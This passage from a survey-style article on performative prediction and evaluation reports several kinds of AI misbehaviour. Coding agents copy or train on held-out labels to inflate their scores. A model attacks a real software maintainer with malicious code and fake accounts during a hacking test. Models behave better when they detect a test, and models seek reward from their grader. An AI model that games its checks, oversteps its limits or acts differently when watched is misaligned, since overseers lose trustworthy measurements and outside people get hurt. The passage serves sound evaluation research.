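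Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this kind of strategic behaviour is an example of Goodhart's law, but that performative prediction is broader. For example, the side road jams even though no driver is trying to manipulate a measure.

### Policies that act over many steps

A policy that acts over several steps helps determine the situations in which it is scored. For example, a support agent that always asks a clarifying question before it answers might solve the customer's problem 90% of the time. A new version that skips the question and answers unclear requests directly might succeed 60% of the time. If the developers test the new version's answers on the old logs, where every request has already been clarified, they may still measure 90%.

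Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning fits their framework if D(θ) is the distribution over the whole sequence of situations and actions that a policy produces. Retraining then means collecting a batch of episodes with one policy, finding the best policy for that batch offline and deploying it. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed. Under this assumption, the support agent meets unclear requests more often, but giving a particular answer to an unclear request leads to the same results as before.

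In **performative reinforcement learning**, the deployed policy also changes how the environment responds to actions. If customers learn that the agent gives a refund to anyone who complains twice, more of them will complain a second time, so the same answer in the same situation leads to a different next step. Debmalya Mandal and others formalised this in 2023 by letting the environment's transition probabilities, which determine what follows each action, depend on the deployed policy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise this work as a counterpart of the retraining theorem: if the transitions are not too sensitive to the policy, repeated retraining converges to a stable policy. The objective includes a penalty because total reward alone lacks the strong convexity the proof needs.

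This is only a guarantee of stability, so the agent could settle on a policy that is best given that customers complain twice, even though under another policy they would not have. A log collected under the old policy also contains no evidence about how customers would respond to the new one.

### Benchmarks built from a model's failures

In a **dynamic benchmark**, the organisers deliberately change the test set by adding cases that current models get wrong. They hope models will keep improving by learning from their mistakes. The population that models are tested on therefore depends on earlier models.

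Suppose model A fails on 10% of ordinary items, and the next test set is half ordinary items and half items that A failed. Model B solves all of A's failures but fails on 20% of the items that A solved. B scores 91% on the new test and A scores 45%, although A is right on 90% of ordinary items and B on 82%. If the organisers then replace A's failures with B's, A scores 95% and B scores 41%, and the top-scoring model could keep alternating forever if they repeat the process.

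Keeping the failures from earlier rounds prevents this cycle, but progress can still stall. In 2023, Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt analysed benchmarks that alternate between collecting failures and fitting a new model. They proved that performance improves at first but can plateau after only three rounds, and that label errors make matters worse. A design that arranges the rounds in a hierarchy guarantees more progress but is much more complex to run.

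Similar loops arise when later models train on the outputs of earlier ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining a generative model on its own outputs remains stable as long as those outputs make up a small enough share of the data.

### Doubts about the framework

The theorems depend on constants that developers rarely know. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, argue that nobody can establish the smoothness constant β without knowing the distribution map. The number of samples needed to estimate the earth mover's distance also grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Zhong, Liu and Liu instead measure how much the gradient of the loss changes between deployments, and strengthen the convexity of the loss until retraining converges. Their proof covers several competing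 firms, but the measurement applies only to the policies that come up during retraining.

Kehrenberg and colleagues question other assumptions. A distribution map that depends on a model's exact parameters implies that people can react to those parameters, but most people see only a few of its outputs. The basic framework also assumes that the population settles before the next deployment. Traffic may settle within hours, but borrowers can take years to adapt to a lending rule. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for developers who must wait that long for real data.

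The evidence is also mostly theoretical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records a real distribution map across many deployed models, because collecting one could be expensive or unethical and would cover only the models tried. Most experiments take a fixed data set and add an invented reaction to the model. They show whether an algorithm works when people react as assumed, but they don't test that assumption.

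*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes the field for treating performativity as a technical problem to solve by finding an equilibrium. It argues that every applied model changes the world it describes, and that the right response is continuous oversight by institutions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their formalism does not adequately capture a related effect described by the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which classifying people creates new social categories and changes old ones in an ongoing loop.

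## Policies that recognise tests or learn about them by other routes

A policy can get a misleading score even if it leaves the population unchanged and the evaluator makes no mistakes. The theory also assumes that the analyst learns about the holdout set only through the mechanism's answers, and that the policy behaves the same way on test items as it does in use. An AI agent can break the first assumption by opening a file that contains the holdout data, and the second by recognising that it is being tested and behaving differently.

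### Information that bypasses the mechanism

The guarantees depend on counting what the answers reveal. In the one-bit experiment of Bertran and colleagues, the feedback up to the seventh improvement fitted into 24 bits, which gave a margin of 4.7 points for 5,000 examples. Now suppose the agent's working folder also contains the 5,000 labels, each a yes or a no. There are 2^5000 possible label files, and the union bound over all of them gives a margin of

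√((5,000·ln 2 + ln 40) / 10,000) ≈ 0.59.

A margin of 59 points is useless, and adding examples to the holdout set doesn't shrink it, because the label file grows too. An agent that copies the labels into its predictions scores 100% regardless of its accuracy on the population.

The guarantee of differential privacy also fails, because post-processing doesn't cover an analyst who opens the file and uses the data again. The mechanism's records might still show almost all of the query budget unused.

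A language model can also learn about a test during pretraining, the first stage of its training. Pretraining uses huge amounts of text from the web, where many public benchmarks appear. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 10% of 10,000 test items and is right on 70% of the rest. It scores 73% on its first submission, before it has used any budget, and adding noise or rounding does not remove the extra three points.

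Fresh test items remove the advantage of memorisation, so memorisation is a form of sampling error, but the number of queries doesn't predict it. Ulurmak and Kurban cite surveys that advise benchmark owners to protect, update or redesign their test sets. They name LiveBench as a benchmark that draws on recent sources to limit memorisation.

Write access to the scoring code is worse still, because an agent that can change how the score is computed can make it independent of the sample. No theorem about samples then applies to the score.

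### Coding agents with the labels in reach

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents, which are language models that edit and run programs, take such a shortcut when a user watches only one score. The study adapted 34 Kaggle competitions on tables, text and images. Each agent received training data, a public evaluation file with its labels, and code to improve. In each of up to 30 rounds, the agent edited the code, then the user reported the new public score and demanded a better one. A hidden private set showed whether the gains were real.

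Thirteen agents attempted each of 34 tasks three times, for 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues counted 403 runs (30%) in which an agent used the public labels as a shortcut, though their conclusion gives 462. Shortcuts occurred in every task, and only one agent never took one. Agents that did better on the private sets took shortcuts more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. A language model identified the shortcuts and agreed with human markers on 197 of 214 rounds. Of its 17 mistakes, 15 were missed shortcuts, so the true rate is probably higher.

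The agent copied the labels into its predictions in about half of the offending rounds and trained on them in about half. In roughly a tenth, it tuned its settings on the public file, which is the ordinary adaptive reuse that the theory describes. In an earlier trial with 200 public examples, all ten runs reached a public score of 100%, while private accuracy stayed near 81%.

Chen and colleagues then varied the user's tone, using three tasks and four of the stronger agents, which gives 12 runs per setting.

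| User's tone | Runs with a shortcut by round 5 | Average round of the first shortcut | Private performance (rank from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 3 of 12 | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Demanding | 7 of 12 | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| Insistent | 9 of 12 | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.2 | 0.31 |

Pressure brought shortcuts forward until the tone became abusive, which partly reversed the effect. Private performance fell at every step.

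Agents took fewer shortcuts when the instruction was explicit. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs took a shortcut. With a reminder to treat the labels as a held-out test set, nine did. One agent that received the reminder decided not to train on the labels, then copied them into its submission anyway. When the prompt explicitly banned using the labels for training, tuning or prediction, one run in 12 took a shortcut. With so few runs, the true rate under the ban could be from almost zero to 38%.

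A ban changes the analyst's behaviour but leaves the channel open, so it can't guarantee protection against every analyst. Bertran and colleagues closed the channel by keeping the validation examples out of the agents' workspace, and AIRA2 also hid its evaluation labels. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this kind of protection on 13 models doing multi-step data-processing tasks. In one run, the agent found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and restricting what agents could reach cut the rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of correct solutions. Some models that hardly ever exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones.

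An agent can break a data rule and still get a high final score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a model that predicts flight delays. The agents could train on flights from 2005 and check their work on labelled flights from 2006, while a million other flights from 2006 stayed hidden. Ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

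The agents in those runs had never seen the hidden flights. The ones that trained on the labelled 2006 file scored 0.786 to 0.829 on the hidden set, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules. These scores are the probability that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Training on the labelled file gave the agents extra data from the right year, so their scores on that file were invalid but their scores on the hidden set were still valid. On flights from 2007, the models from all the runs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code, which is an error of shift.

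### A policy that behaves better when it detects a test

Suppose a policy behaves well with probability 0.99 when it detects a test and 0.80 otherwise. The evaluator judges every case correctly, and the test items involve the same tasks as real use. If the policy detects a share d of the tests, the holdout reports on average

0.99·d + 0.80·(1 − d) = 0.80 + 0.19·d.

If the policy never mistakes real use for a test, it behaves well in 80% of real cases, whatever d is.

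| Share of tests detected | Good behaviour on the holdout | Good behaviour in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 80% | 0 points |
| 25% | 84.8% | 80% | 4.8 points |
| 50% | 89.5% | 80% | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 97.1% | 80% | 17.1 points |
| 100% | 99.0% | 80% | 19.0 points |

With 10,000 items, sampling error is at most about 1.4 points. A fresh test set built the same way gives the same 97.1%, because its items contain the same clues. The theorems still hold, because 97.1% is the correct average for items that look like tests. In the three-part split of the error, the gap counts as shift, although neither the users nor their requests changed.

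A policy may also mistake real use for a test. If it does so in a share f of real cases, and p₁ and p₀ are its probabilities of behaving well when it does and doesn't believe it is in a test, then

gap = (d − f)·(p₁ − p₀).

The gap is zero if either factor is zero. A policy that always suspects a test has d = f = 1, so its score is accurate. The score is also accurate for a policy that detects every test but doesn't change its behaviour.

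The second factor can also be negative. A policy that classifies its surroundings as simulated may take more risks because it predicts no consequences. It then looks worse in the test than it is in use, but it becomes more dangerous in any real situation that it misclassifies as a simulation.

### Evidence from tests of hacking ability

Both kinds of belief matter in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the developer's safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). No harm resulted. Anthropic's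 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

The model had described the people it targeted as simulated. To test whether this belief caused the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. When asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

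The replay shows that asking a policy about an action and watching it act are different queries, and accurate answers to one may not be informative about the other. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, though they say their evidence about the cause is indirect. Of the models they compared, Mythos 5 gave the most invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and they found no invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real.

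They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the model could attack an unrelated third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for Anthropic's more recent models were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

The more recent Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. Suppose a model never attacks when it detects a test. An observed attack rate of 0.3% would then mean a rate of 3% when it doesn't detect a test if it detects 90% of tests, and 30% if it detects 99%.

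GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model mentions a simulation, because some models also do so in real use.

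Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of that mistake. Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.

Recognising a test does not always change behaviour much. In the November 2026 LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For its successor, Fable 5.2, adding the line lowered the rate from 34% to 7%.

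In the formula, the line raises d towards one. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some runs without the line, so the full difference between p₁ and p₀ is probably larger than the 27 points observed. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring method, although it had hardly cheated on most of the purpose-built traps. The author calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

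### Policies that model their grader

A policy doesn't need to recognise tests to do well on them if it always does what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines **reward-seeking** as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. While the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically, so neither a high score nor a larger test set can distinguish them. Their behaviour differs when the grader is wrong or when there is no grader, as is usual in ordinary use.

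To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues change the belief and leave the task alone:

1. They write two sets of synthetic documents. One set implies that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership values honesty, and the other implies the reverse.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

They put the belief into the training documents because a model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt, or treat it as a sign of a test.

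They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to its supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents implied that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if they implied that it rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Across 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader's style over other people's also tended to grow, though the trend varied from test to test.

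Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 points on average in a version of an open model that other people had trained this way, compared with 33 in the original.

These versions of o3 never had safety training, so the results don't show how a released model behaves. The documents also affect more than the intended belief. Both sets made the early version keep its promises more often, perhaps because they mention honesty so much.

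Reward-seeking can spread even though developers do not set out to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait that did not affect the reward became more common if it tended to accompany high-quality actions, and rarer if it tended to accompany poor ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

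*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for the speed. With group relative policy optimisation, a behaviour found in a share π of outputs, with an average advantage of Ā over the others, gains weight in each batch in proportion to

π·Ā.

Together with the starting rate, this predicted how common behaviours became during reinforcement learning better than the starting rate alone.

Under the formula, varied training might favour reward-seeking. Suppose 0.1% of a policy's outputs reason about the grader in every environment, 1% of its outputs in each environment use a trick that works only there, and all these behaviours have the same advantage. With one environment, the trick gains weight ten times as fast as reasoning about the grader. With 100 equally common environments, each trick makes up 0.01% of all outputs, so reasoning about the grader gains weight ten times as fast as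 any one trick.

*Physics of RL*, a toy model published in March 2026, leads to the same hypothesis. In the model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework published by van der Weij and others in December 2026, also predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The growth that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 fits this prediction, but they didn't vary the diversity of training, so their result doesn't test whether diversity caused the growth.

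### Problems of measurement

The formula for the gap needs four quantities, and most reports give at most one of them. Anthropic had its audit transcripts reviewed by an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity. A judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company's report gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. In the formula, the 43% figure is evidence about d but not about p₁ − p₀.

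A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Sorting runs by whether they mention a test therefore misclassifies some of them.

Asking the model afterwards has the opposite weakness, because the question may suggest the answer. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, but its reasoning had raised the idea in 2% of runs. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore ask researchers to report the conditions, denominator and scoring procedure behind every claim about awareness.

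Methods for detecting reward-seeking have the same problem. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which a model treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a trap, and sided with the user because it expected the test to reward that.

### Making tests harder to tell from use

Evaluators can try to shrink either factor of the gap. In its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic tries to shrink p₁ − p₀ by asking Claude to act the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Checking that Claude does so requires a test it can't recognise.

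The other approach is to make tests resemble real use, which brings d and f closer together. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test setting and checked it by asking models to tell its transcripts from real deployment data. None of the tested models could do so reliably. If a model classifies an even mix of the two correctly with probability a, then d − f = 2a − 1. At 55% accuracy, d − f is 0.10, and the policy with probabilities 0.99 and 0.80 has a gap of 1.9 points. Even a policy that always behaves well in apparent tests and never otherwise would have a gap of only ten points.

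This is a bound only if the model can't detect more than its answers reveal. A realistic test can also omit the situations that matter. UK AISI found no research sabotage by three Anthropic models in this setting, but warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

If a policy still recognises some tests, evaluators can vary how often it does so. Suppose the policy scores 97.1% on a test that it detects 90% of the time and 85.7% on a more realistic version that it detects 30% of the time. A straight line through the two points gives 80% at a detection rate of zero, which is the correct score in deployment if the policy never mistakes deployment for a test. The estimate depends on accurate measurements of the detection rates, and it fails if the two versions differ in difficulty.

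Developers can also randomly sample cases from ordinary use after the fact. Nobody has chosen the cases when the policy acts, so it has no clue to react to, and the usual margins for sampling error apply to its real behaviour. But the sample shows harm only after it has happened, and rare harm takes a lot of data to find. A developer has to review about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000.
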